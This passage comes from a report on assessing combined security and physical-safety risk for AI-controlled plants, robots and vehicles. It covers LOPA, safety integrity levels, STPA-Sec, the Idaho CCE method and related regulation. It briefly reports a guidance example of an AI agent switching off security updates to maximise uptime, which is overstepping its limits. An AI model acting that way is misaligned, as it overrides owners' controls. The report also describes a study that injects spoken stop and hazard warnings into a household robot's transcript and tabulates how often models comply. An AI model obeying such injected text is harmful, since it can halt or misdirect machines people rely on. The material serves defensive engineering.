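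People can take over from a compromised AI controller only if their controls bypass it, as a handwheel on a valve does. A stop button on a tablet will not work if it only sends a message to the software that the intruder controls. The Unitree humanoid that DARKNAVY hijacked did not respond to its official remote control for much the same reason. Jeffries and colleagues include people among the protection layers for a plant whose safety instrumented system (SIS) is not fully working, with staff watching the process themselves and triggering the emergency shutdown by hand.

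Manual operation also takes many people. Maroochy Shire had 142 pumping stations, and its crews could not keep up. Suppose, for illustration, that each station needs a visit every four hours and each visit takes half an hour, including the drive. One crew could look after eight stations, so the network would need 18 crews on duty at all times. No owner would employ that many just in case. An owner can repeat this calculation with real visiting times before counting manual operation as a fallback.

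When an AI controller takes over operators' work, they gradually lose the manual skill they need in an emergency. Someone who adjusts a furnace by hand every working day practices more than 200 times a year. Once a model makes the adjustments, she takes over only when it fails, and by then the furnace is probably behaving strangely and her screen may show false readings. Regular shifts without the AI would keep her in practice and would also reveal problems such as a seized handwheel or a missing instruction sheet, but they would give up some of the efficiency that the AI was installed to provide.

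### When stopping is dangerous

Many protection layers work by stopping the machine. A stopped conveyor is harmless, but a car that stops in the fast lane may cause a collision, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop at all. A humanoid robot can fall if it loses power, and some weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms). According to Popular Science, the German manufacturer Neura Robotics is designing its robots to collapse on the spot if their joints break, because this is safer than toppling onto someone.

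Designers have to choose a safe action for each machine. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its safety controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

For a driverless car, the equivalent is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to the least dangerous state it can reach, such as a stop on the hard shoulder with its hazard lights on. A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and braking gently at 2 m/s² takes 12.5 seconds and about 156 metres to stop. If it covered that distance without sensors and its heading was wrong by one degree, it would end up 2.7 metres to one side of its intended path. The manoeuvre therefore needs working sensors as well as steering and brakes.

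A separate computer with its own sensors can still bring the car to the shoulder if an attacker controls only the AI model, but not if the attacker also controls the steering. A tunnel or bridge may have no shoulder to stop on. If an attack affects a hundred cars at once, the stopped cars may block the lane that ambulances need.

An attacker's goal may be to make the machine stop. Steinberg and Gal tested this kind of attack on a simulated household robot. Its language model received a task, a picture of a room and a transcript of what the microphone had picked up. They inserted warnings of a few words into the transcript, either orders to stop or reports of a hazard. They tried four models, each with seven sets of instructions about how to treat speech. The table shows the results for the five most effective warnings. "Disruption" covers full stops, needless calls for human help and replies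 that only acknowledge the warning.

| Instruction to the model | Full stops, average of four models | Disruption, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust speech | 68% | 45% to 96% |
| Act only on registered voices | 58% | 44% to 100% |
| Look for confirmation in the picture | 31% | 11% to 86% |
| Become cautious but do not stop | 24% | 25% to 100% |
| Reason through four steps first | 22% | 14% to 100% |
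| Treat all speech as unreliable | 12% | 5% to 98% |
| Wait for three signals within five seconds | 9% | 5% to 87% |

The instruction about registered voices did little because the model receives only text and cannot recognise a voice. Telling the models to distrust all speech worked much better against the attack, but their response rate to genuine hazards then fell below 7%. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B had all the highest disruption figures, but it often gave empty acknowledgements even without an attack. Under the instruction to distrust speech, its disruption figure was 98%, and the attack accounted for only 31.5 percentage points of that.

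Models generally stopped more often after two different warnings than after the same warning twice. Qwen stopped in 90.0% of cases after two different warnings and in 45.8% after a repeated one, while the rates for Google's Gemini-3-Flash were 77.5% and 75.0%. Steinberg and Gal write that variety makes the attack two to four times as effective, but in their results for the strongest warnings, two different ones were at most twice as effective as a repeated one. They suspect that the models treat two different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. Both warnings came through the same microphone, so one attacker could supply both, and they are no more independent than two safety systems on one network.

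The experiment covers only the model's decisions, with no physical robot and no real microphone. It does show why instructing the model to be more sceptical is a poor remedy. A robot should stop for a warning if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the warning is real, H is the harm if it is real and the robot carries on, and C is the cost of stopping. If a needless stop costs $5 and an injury costs $100,000, the robot should stop whenever p is above 1 in 20,000. An attacker could make 99.9% of all warnings false, and stopping would still be the right choice. For a car on a motorway, C includes the danger of a collision from behind, so the threshold is much higher and a false warning can itself injure someone.

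A better remedy is to check the warning independently of the language model. Steinberg and Gal recommend verifying the speaker's voice before the text reaches the model, or using hardware interlocks, though they tested neither. The false report of an overheating motor succeeded more often than the false report of a spill, probably because a camera can show a dry floor but not a motor's temperature. A temperature sensor wired to the motor's power supply would make the spoken report unnecessary.

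Workers also need a way to stop the robot without relying on its microphone, such as a physical emergency button. An intruder could press the button too, but would have to be in the warehouse each time. An attacker who compromised an online service that transcribes speech for many robots could stop them all at once.

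## How should a risk assessment combine security with physical safety?

A risk assessment lists what could go wrong with a machine, estimates how bad and how frequent each outcome would be, and helps the owner decide which protection to pay for. Safety engineers estimate frequency by counting failures. This works well for pumps that wear out and valves that stick, but it needs changes to deal with an attacker, who can choose which parts fail and when.

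In a hypothetical chemical plant, an AI model decides how fast raw material should flow into a reactor, and a programmable logic controller (PLC) moves the feed valve to match. If too much flows in, the pressure rises until the reactor bursts, which could kill anyone nearby. An alarm prompts an operator to cut the feed from her screen. If she doesn't, and the pressure crosses a fixed limit, an interlock in the safety instrumented system (SIS) closes a second valve. If that fails too, a spring-loaded relief valve should open.

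### Failure rates and safety integrity levels

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on protective equipment working when needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a general standard for it, IEC 61508, and a version for process plants, IEC 61511.

Engineers begin with f₀, the frequency of the event that starts the trouble. They then estimate each layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails at the moment the plant needs it. Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, multiplies these figures:

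f = f₀ × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × PFD₃

Suppose that the feed control goes wrong 0.1 times a year, that the alarm and operator together fail 1 time in 10, and that the interlock and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. The reactor then bursts

0.1 × 1/10 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 times a year

or once in a million years on average. All these figures are invented.

In practice, the PFD of an interlock depends on how often engineers test it. A hidden fault does no harm until the interlock has to act, so it can go unnoticed until the next test. If hidden faults occur λ times a year and the tests are T years apart, each fault lasts for half an interval on average, and

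PFD ≈ λT / 2

One hidden fault in 50 years and a yearly test give 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, the figure in the example.

The standards sort protective functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions that have to act many times a day, such as stopping a warehouse robot when someone is in its path, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

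| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

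Without its interlock, the example reactor would burst once in 10,000 years. An owner who will tolerate only one burst in a million years therefore needs an interlock that fails at most 1 time in 100, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the third part of IEC 61511, illustrates several ways of choosing a SIL but does not prescribe one for any particular application.

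The 0.1 for the feed control is the least well-supported number in the example, because nobody has decades of failure records for an AI model. IEC 61511 limits how low a failure rate an owner can claim. Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, puts the limit for ordinary control systems at 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year. An owner who claims a lower rate has to treat the controller as SIL 1 safety equipment.

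An AI model could hardly meet that requirement. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 prescribes how engineers must specify, write and test it. But a learned model has no hand-written rules to check against a specification. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards of critical infrastructure, and that language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions there. A cautious team therefore treats the model as a possible cause of accidents and never as a protection layer. The team also starts a new failure record after each retraining, because even ten years without failures in the old version may be little evidence that the new one is reliable.

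### Adding an attacker to the calculation

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) multiplies the failure probabilities of the protection layers, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. *A Modified Layer of Protection Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2019) points out that LOPA leaves out deliberate attacks, and that such attacks violate the method's mathematical assumptions. The safety consultancy exida notes in *Cybersecurity Risks to Automated Safeguards* that an intruder with a single point of entry may be able to compromise several layers at once.

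Suppose that once in 100 years, on average, an attacker opens the plant's feed valve and disables the alarm and the interlock together. Only the relief valve remains, so attacks burst the reactor

1/100 × 1 × 1 × 1/100 = 1/10,000 times a year

That is 100 times the accidental risk. A team that counted only accidents would have missed 99% of the danger.

Now suppose the owner has put the interlock out of the attacker's reach. It still fails 1 time in 100 for ordinary reasons, so the attack adds

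1/100 × 1 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000 times a year

and the total risk is only twice the accidental risk.

If attackers can reach the interlock, they could add as much risk as all the accidents combined, even if an owner is right that one attack in 100 years is too pessimistic. One such attack in 10,000 years would be enough, because 1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000.

The relief valve's figure is probably too favourable as well. The failure rate of 1 in 100 applies when the valve has to open at a random moment, but an attacker who has read the maintenance schedule can strike while the valve is in the workshop, or can overload it. The PFD formula has a similar weakness. An attacker who disables the interlock the day after its yearly test leaves the plant exposed for a full year, twice the average for a random fault. Malicious software might also make the interlock pass the next test.

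### Security levels

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. The owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and conduits, which are the connections between zones. Each zone gets a target security level (SL) from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual misuse, and level 2 against an attacker with simple methods and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 protect against a highly motivated attacker who knows industrial systems, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive resources at level 4.

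In the example plant, the AI model's server, the PLC and the SIS would each have their own zone. The conduit from the model to the PLC might carry only feed targets within a fixed range. For robots and other machinery, BSI's *Safety of machinery* gives guidance on applying the same standards, since an attack can lead to a safety function being bypassed.

An assessor can't convert a security level (SL) into a safety integrity level (SIL), despite the similar names. According to *Security process hazard analysis review* (2016) by Edward Marszal of Kenexis, a SIL is a band of probabilities, while an SL is a set of qualitative requirements for designing and running a system. A zone at SL 3 has stronger protection than one at SL 2, but no one can claim from the level that 99 in 100 attacks on the zone will fail, so an assessor can't use it as a factor in the multiplication for a layer of protection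 analysis (LOPA).

Marszal proposes choosing the security level based on the accident studies that most process plants already have. For each accident scenario, the team asks whether an attacker who had taken over the plant's computers could cause the accident and defeat every safeguard. If so, the severity of the outcome determines the security level.

Marszal's example is a reactor that needs cold hydrogen to keep its reaction from running away. An intruder could shut off the hydrogen, freeze the readings on the operators' screens and block the SIS. The owner's risk criteria require level 2 if the resulting fire might kill one person, and level 4 if the reactor might instead release a toxic cloud that kills several people outside the plant. Marszal considers level 4 very difficult and expensive to reach.

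He therefore suggests a safeguard without software. A second temperature sensor feeds a relay, and when the reactor gets too hot, the relay cuts the electrical signal that holds a safety valve open. An intruder can't disable the relay over a network. The relay and the SIS share the valve, so a jammed valve would defeat both, but jamming is an ordinary fault that the team can count like any other. With the relay in place, the scenario no longer requires any particular security level.

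Marszal's test is quick, but it can miss a large risk. In the invented plant, an intruder could cause the overfeeding and defeat the alarm and the interlock, but not the relief valve. Because one safeguard survives, the team moves on to the next scenario. Yet in the LOPA, the risk from attacks in this same scenario was 100 times the accidental risk, because the relief valve fails 1 time in 100. A team that uses the test should also check whether the surviving safeguard is good enough by itself.

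### Paired analyses for vehicles

Suppose a driverless lorry delivers the plant's raw material by road and reverses into an unloading bay. Carmakers analyse such a vehicle twice, once for malfunctions using ISO 26262 and once for attacks using ISO/SAE 21434.

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S0 to S3, exposure (how common the situation is) from E0 to E4, and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm) from C0 to C3. The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. If none of the ratings is zero, engineers can find the level given in the standard's table by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while anything lower needs only normal quality management.

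Suppose the lorry is reversing and fails to stop for a worker behind it. The worker could die (S3), and nobody is on board to brake (C3). If the lorry spends less than 1% of its driving time reversing near people, exposure is E2. The three ratings add up to 8, so the function that should stop the lorry needs ASIL B.

The low exposure rating makes sense for a random fault, which will probably occur when no one is behind the lorry. But an attacker with access to the lorry's cameras can wait until a worker steps behind it. With the highest exposure rating, E4, the same failure would require ASIL D.

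ISO/SAE 21434 replaces exposure with the feasibility of the attack. The team lists what an attacker might want to control, traces the routes to it, and rates how difficult each route is. One way to rate a route is by the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge and opportunity the attacker would need. The team then combines feasibility with impact, which can be injury, financial loss or loss of privacy, to get a risk value from 1 to 5. If someone without special knowledge could use the fleet's internet service to make the lorry reverse, the value would normally be 5.

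Combining the security and safety assessments works only if the two teams exchange results. The safety team's list of dangerous movements shows the security team which commands matter most, and the security team can point out where the safety team's ratings treat something as chance that an attacker could control. Attack feasibility ratings also go out of date quickly, because an attack route that requires a specialist today becomes easy when someone publishes a tool for it.

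ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. Engineers use another standard, ISO 21448, for cases where the vehicle's AI model misjudges a scene even though everything works as designed.

### STPA-Sec

System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec) starts with the losses the owner can't accept and works backwards to the commands that could cause them. It extends a safety method, STPA, and has the same early steps.

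For the chemical plant, the unacceptable losses might be a death and a toxic release. The team draws every controller, the commands it sends and the readings it receives. The drawing includes people, such as the manager who sets production goals for the AI model. The team then looks for four kinds of unsafe command.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example in the plant |
|---|---|
| A harmful command | The model raises the feed while the cooling is off |
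| A missing command | The model fails to cut the feed as pressure climbs |
| A command at the wrong time | The PLC opens the feed valve before the cooling starts |
| A command that lasts too long or stops too soon | The PLC ends the cooling while the material is still reacting |

The team adds deliberate causes only at the last step, when it asks how each command could come about. The model might increase the feed while the cooling is off because a flow sensor has broken, or because an intruder is replaying yesterday's readings. One rule covers both causes: the feed valve must close whenever cooling water stops flowing, whatever the model commands. If water pushing on a paddle in the pipe holds the valve's switch closed, the intruder can't override the rule over the network.

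STPA-Sec suits AI controllers because an accident may occur without any part failing. Suppose a plant's managers reward the model for output, an engineer retrains it on winter data, and in summer the cooling water is warmer than in any of its training examples. The model might then issue a harmful command. An analyst using layer of protection analysis (LOPA) would have no failed component to count, but one using STPA-Sec would still list the command.

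However, the method doesn't rank its findings, so a team may finish with 200 ways to reach an unsafe command and no indication of which to fix first. The team also can't use the method to prove that the list is complete, because the result depends on how well the people drawing the diagram know the plant.

### The Idaho method

In Idaho National Laboratory's Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), the team assumes that the attacker is already inside the system, has every password, understands the process and can afford the necessary equipment and experts (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020, *CCE Phase 1*).

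The team first lists events that would cripple the organisation, drawing on past accidents and natural disasters as well as known attacks, and removes those that no one could cause through computers. It scores the others from 0 to 5 on six criteria and gives each criterion a weight. With the example weights, which come from specialists in the electricity industry, the sum is

3 × area + 3 × duration + 3 × breadth + 2 × confidence + 2 × safety + 1 × cost

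Area is the size of the outage, breadth is how widely the attack spreads, and confidence reflects whether the owner could trust the system after repairing it. The highest possible sum is 70, and the team converts each result to a percentage of that. Freeman and colleagues apply the method to a real accident in which a new steam turbine lost its lubricating oil after a power interruption. Repairs and lost income came to $42 million, and the accident scores 38 points, or 54%.

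These weights would be a poor choice for the chemical plant. An event that killed several people but had no other effect would score 2 × 5 = 10 out of 70 points, or 14%. A long, widespread power cut that hurt nobody could score 45 points, or 64%. Raising the safety weight to 3 would increase the fatal event's score only to 15 out of 75, or 20%. Freeman and colleagues encourage organisations to change the criteria and weights, but it would be simpler to carry every potentially fatal event into the next phase, whatever its score.

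In the second phase, the team maps everything connected with the chosen event, including suppliers and maintenance, and looks for anything that is trusted without verification. In the plant, the PLC might accept any feed target that arrives from the model's server. In the third phase, the team plans the attack as an attacker would. To burst the reactor, the attacker would need to know the relief valve's capacity, so the team records which documents contain it, where they are and who can open them. An attempt to copy one of those files could then be an early warning.

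The last phase looks for protections, which make it impossible to cause the event through computers alone. The laboratory's example is a storage tank with a float switch that physically cuts the pump's power when the tank is full. A pressure switch wired to the reactor's feed pump would do the same job. If that switch failed 1 time in 100 for mechanical reasons, and there was one attack every 100 years, the risk would fall from one burst in 10,000 years to one in a million years, the same as when the attacker could not reach the interlock.

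Where physical protection is impractical, the team relies instead on detecting the attacker, limiting the damage and recovering quickly. Richard Wyman argues in *Consider the consequences* that defenders should protect the physical process as well as the computers, because an attack on a control system begins in the computers but has its most serious effects in the process.

### Can anyone estimate how often attacks will come?

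LOPA needs an attack frequency, while the Idaho method starts by assuming that the attacker has succeeded. Specialists disagree about which approach is better.

The best reason to estimate likelihood is that no owner can defend against everything. An owner who looks only at consequences might spend the whole budget on protecting the reactor from an attack that would take a dozen specialists, and leave the default password on the pumps next door. The ISA, a professional body for automation engineers, expresses risk as consequence multiplied by likelihood, where likelihood combines the system's weaknesses with the chance that someone has the skill, resources and motivation to exploit them. IEC 61511 also requires a security risk assessment of the SIS that covers likelihood, according to InstMC's *Cyber security in industry*. But Control Global's *Secure the SIS* notes that the standard gives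 only an outline of how to carry out the assessment.

The argument against estimating attack frequency is that attacks have no stable rate. Engineers know how often valves stick because thousands of similar valves have been in use for years, and publishing a description of a valve doesn't make it stick more often. An attack can become far more likely overnight, when a flaw becomes public or a political conflict begins. Public incident counts are too incomplete to supply a rate for one plant. *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity* (Marszal and McGlone, 2019) lists the frequency of deliberate attack among the inherent problems of existing methods. A guessed frequency also looks as reliable in the formula as a measured one, and a manager who wants to avoid an expensive change can choose a guess that makes the risk look acceptable.

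Idaho National Laboratory avoids the problem by assuming that a skilled and determined attacker who targets a system will get in. Its *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* favours engineering changes that limit or eliminate the consequences of an attack, which work regardless of how often attacks occur.

The invented plant shows how much depends on the estimate. The table gives the average time between bursts caused by attacks.

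| Time between attacks | Attacker can reach the interlock | Attacker cannot reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1,000 years | 100,000 years |
| 100 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
| 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 10 million years |
| 10,000 years | 1 million years | 100 million years |

Two honest analysts could choose the top and bottom rows and reach risk estimates that differ by a factor of 1,000. But in every row, moving the interlock out of attackers' reach cuts the risk by a factor of 100, so the team can establish that benefit without knowing how often attacks will occur.

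To decide whether the benefit is worth its price, the owner needs only a rough idea of the frequency. Suppose the separation costs $50,000 and lasts 20 years, and that a burst would cost $100 million, including a value for lives lost. If attacks come F times a year, separation prevents about 0.0099 × F bursts a year, and it pays for itself when

0.0099 × F × 20 × $100,000,000 > $50,000

or when F is more than about 0.0025, one attack in 400 years. Specialists who could never agree on F may still agree that it lies on one side of that line.

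The two camps differ less in practice than in their slogans. In the last phase of the Idaho method, the team returns to likelihood to rank the remedies, considering how difficult each attack would be and whether attackers have already used the technique. For outcomes that could kill people, it is safer to start by assuming that an attack succeeds, because an error in estimating its likelihood could hide the whole danger. For the many lesser problems, such as a stolen production record or a day's lost output, a rough judgement of likelihood is better than treating them all alike.

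### When safety and security conflict

A safety controller's certificate usually applies to a particular version of its software. A security patch creates a new version, which the manufacturer may have to retest before the certificate covers it. Until then, the owner can keep running the certified version, which has a known flaw, or install the patch and run software that the certificate does not cover.

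Suppose the patch at the invented plant closes the attacker's only route to the interlock, but has a 1 in 500 chance of introducing a fault that disables the interlock unnoticed. The interlock's PFD rises from 0.01 to about 0.012, and the accidental risk rises from 1 to 1.2 bursts per million years. The patch still reduces the total risk if attacks come more often than about once in 50,000 years. Testing the patch on a spare controller would make the choice easier, and the owner can meanwhile disconnect the SIS from every other network. If engineers rely on that connection to see the system's fault warnings, someone will have to read them at the cabinet instead.

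Passwords can delay emergency action. An operator with 54 seconds to stop a reactor doesn't have time for a 20-second login, and if she mistypes her password three times under stress and her account locks for 15 minutes, she may lose the reactor. Designers can make stopping easier than starting. A button on the wall can stop the feed without a password, while restarting it or changing a limit requires one. The owner then relies on the control room's door to keep strangers away from the button. If the password-free stop were also available over the network, an intruder could shut down the plant at any time.

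Automatic security responses can cause accidents too. Office security software may disconnect a computer within seconds of suspicious activity, which usually does little more than interrupt someone's work. If it disconnects the server that adjusts a reactor's cooling, the PLC may hold the last setting while the reaction heats up. The security and safety teams need to agree in advance what the PLC does when the AI model becomes unavailable, for example returning to a fixed, low feed rate. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise owners to define thresholds for returning the plant to control without AI.

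Encryption adds a delay, which matters little for a tank but may matter for a robot's brake. The safety team has to include this delay when it calculates stopping distances.

### A procedure for a team

No single method does the whole job. A team can combine their most useful parts as follows:

1. Bring together people who know the process, the safety equipment, the networks and the AI model, along with operators who work night shifts. Agree on the losses that the owner can't accept.
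2. Draw the control loop as it is today, with every source of data, remote connection and supplier. Idaho National Laboratory's *CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* has teams document mechanical and electrical parts as well as programmable ones and networks, which helps them find safeguards that don't depend on software.
3. List the commands that could cause each loss, using the four kinds from STPA-Sec. Leave the question of accident or attack until later.
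4. Calculate the accidental risk with LOPA, giving the AI model no credit as a protection layer.
5. Assume that an attacker controls the AI model and everything he could reach from it. Cross out each layer that shares a network, sensor, password or engineer's laptop with those systems, and calculate the chance of an accident with the layers that remain.
6. If an attack could still kill someone and the remaining layers aren't reliable enough, add one that works without software, or separate an existing one. Compare the time that people and devices need to respond with the time the process allows.
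7. Set security levels for the zones that still depend on software, and fix the easiest routes of attack first.
8. Check every new security measure for delays in an emergency, and every new safety measure for new ways in.
9. Test the result on the real equipment. Switch off the AI model during a quiet shift and see whether the plant goes to its safe setting and whether the operators can run it.

The finished risk assessment has to be kept confidential, because an attacker could learn from it which safeguards to defeat and in what order. Freeman and colleagues have teams write a data protection plan before collecting details of the system.

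The team should also write down the assumptions behind its figures, because a change in any of them is a reason to reassess. Such changes include retraining or replacing the AI model, giving it a new data source, a new command or a remote connection, and changing the raw material or operating conditions. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend that suppliers tell owners when they find signs that an AI product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. The team should reopen the assessment when it receives such a notice, or when a new flaw is published in any of the plant's controllers.

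Some changes need a response before a meeting can be held. If engineers bypass the interlock for a repair, its probability of failure on demand (PFD) becomes 1, and the accidental risk in the example rises a hundredfold until they reconnect it. The owner needs to decide in advance how to operate during a bypass, such as by running the reactor at half its normal feed.

The Triton attack showed that an unexplained shutdown needs a security investigation as well as a mechanical one, even if the plant restarts normally.

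## What do governments and standards require?

As of December 2026, most government publications on AI in industrial plants are voluntary guidance for owners. The binding rules apply mainly to products such as machines and cars, and the European Union has several that overlap. Few of these rules require anyone to assess security and physical safety together. The EU's Machinery Regulation has the clearest such requirement and applies from 20 January 2027.

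### Advice from security agencies

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), as NSA (2025) announced. CISA and ASD's ACSC led the work, which has four principles:

1. Understand the risks that AI adds, and train staff to check its output.
2. Ask whether the plant needs AI at all or whether established technology would do. Make vendors disclose the AI in their products and let the owner switch it off.
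3. Decide who is responsible for the AI system, and test it on separate equipment before it goes anywhere near production.
4. Keep people in charge of safety, record what the AI receives and does, and prepare for its failure.

The guidance is strictest about language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT) because they can generate plausible but false information. The agencies accept small predictive models as a way to help keep a process in a safe state.

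They also allow AI to act directly on the controls, but urge caution. Where a model rewrites control logic, they want a person to have to step in at predefined points, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation.

The agencies recommend that owners add the ways an AI system can fail, and the steps for bypassing or replacing it, to both their functional safety procedures and their cyberattack response plans. The safety and security teams would then at least know about the same failures. But the guidance has no method for estimating the combined safety and security risk, and a disclaimer makes every action in it voluntary.

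American agencies went further in April 2026 with CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology*, which covers OT in general. Under zero trust, no user or device gets access merely because it is already inside the network. CISA and its partners warn that applying zero trust in a plant exactly as in an office is neither reasonable nor feasible. For example, an ordinary network scan can knock an old controller offline.

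The agencies therefore want every change to a plant's systems, including a new security rule, to pass safety and engineering reviews. They recommend separating control systems from safety systems and keeping emergency access that strict login rules can't block. Their risk assessment starts with the plant's critical processes and combines automated data with expert judgement to rate the likelihood of an attack and its physical consequences. The agencies wrote this advice for US government organisations, but any owner can use it.

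*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. These agents plan and act without continuous human direction. In one of the paper's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime switches off security updates because they require a restart. The same could happen in a plant if a manager rewarded an agent for uninterrupted production.

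An owner who took this advice literally could not let a language-model agent set a reactor's feed rate. However, ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it for office IT, so it doesn't cover valves or motors. They do recommend analysing agents' security with system-theoretic methods, which include STPA-Sec.

### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies directly in every EU member state, without national legislation. It sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone can sell it in the EU, and two of them concern attackers.

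Under the requirement headed "Protection against corruption", connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The maker must identify the software and data that the machine needs to meet the safety requirements, and protect them against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also record evidence of any intervention in that software. The requirement should keep off the market machines with flaws like those exploited by UniPwn, the Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots.

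Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation. If a machine's behaviour evolves through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

These provisions require makers to consider attacks as part of the machine's safety assessment, so they can't leave attacks to a security team that never sees the list of physical hazards. But the assessment covers only "reasonably foreseeable" attacks. Makers and regulators may disagree about which attacks those are, though a maker would struggle to argue that a published attack on a similar robot was unforeseeable.

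The EU's new Machinery Regulation has no transition period. A machine placed on the market up to 19 January 2027 has to meet only the older Machinery Directive, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. If industrial equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, as NIST estimates, many factories will run machines built to the old rules until around 2040.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers almost all products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to programmable logic controllers (PLCs). Makers have to assess each product's security risks, sell it without known exploitable flaws and supply security updates for as long as customers can be expected to use it, normally at least five years.

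Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw in their product, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The reporting duty covers products already on the market. Even if it had applied in 2025, Unitree might not have had to report UniPwn, because a demonstration by researchers is not active exploitation by an attacker.

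The act's risk assessment is mainly about security. It also requires makers to minimise the impact of incidents on users' health and safety, so an assessment of a robot arm should include the people it could hit. But makers don't have to calculate whether the remaining safeguards are good enough, as a safety engineer would.

### The AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the attacks on models described earlier. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour, including through poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause errors. These systems must also cope with ordinary faults, for example through backups or a fail-safe plan.

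The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, for listed sensitive uses, including AI safety components in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. For AI in regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

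A maker that has sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type without meeting Article 15, as long as the design stays the same. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to each unit separately. A water utility controller that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 without meeting Article 15, but each new unit would have to comply with the Cyber Resilience Act.

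The Omnibus also exempted machinery from the AI Act's main technical requirements, so Article 15 will never apply directly to a factory robot. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, but the result depends on what the Commission writes.

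The meaning of "safety component" also became narrower for AI, at least in intention. The law's introduction now says that AI used solely for automation or to optimise performance has no safety function, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. The maker of a model that adjusts a reactor's feed to save energy could therefore cite the introduction to argue that the model is not a safety component, and a regulator could reply that a wrong feed rate can burst the reactor.

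### Vehicles

Cars have had binding security rules for longer. UN Regulation 155 has applied to new vehicle types in the EU since July 2022 and to all new cars there since July 2024. A maker first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, showing that it manages security throughout a vehicle's life, including at its suppliers. It must then assess the security risks of each vehicle type, test its protections and get approval from an approval authority before it can sell the vehicle. After that, it must monitor for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. Many makers use ISO/SAE 21434 for the risk assessment.

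UN Regulation 155 lists many threats, such as false satellite-navigation signals and forged software updates, and names the loss of safe vehicle operation as a possible effect. Carmakers therefore must treat attacks as a safety problem as well as a data problem, but they still analyse malfunctions separately. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, links security and safety more closely. It requires that cyberattacks not impair the system's effectiveness, and makers demonstrate this by complying with Regulation 155.

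The United States has not joined the UN agreement behind Regulation 155, and carmakers there certify their own vehicles. A robotaxi that operates only in California therefore needs no approval under the regulation. Since 2018, however, California has required companies, as a permit condition, to certify that their driverless cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks and false control commands in line with industry best practice.

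### ISO 10218

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. In the 2025 edition, the first revision since 2011, one part covers the robot and another covers the complete installation, or cell, including its fences, conveyors and tools.

This edition of the standard is the first to cover cybersecurity, and it does so only where cybersecurity affects safety. The maker and the integrator (the company that builds the cell) must consider whether unauthorised access could create a hazard and, if so, protect against it. For example, a setting might limit a robot arm to 250 millimetres a second while a worker is inside the fence. An intruder who raised the limit would defeat a safety function, so the setting needs protection. The standard does not cover theft of the robot's production figures, because that would hurt nobody. Engineers use other standards, such as IEC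 62443, for the details of security.

This joint assessment is familiar to robot engineers because it treats the threat as another hazard on their list. But the standard has no test for a backdoor in a learned model or for a note that a robot mistakes for a command.

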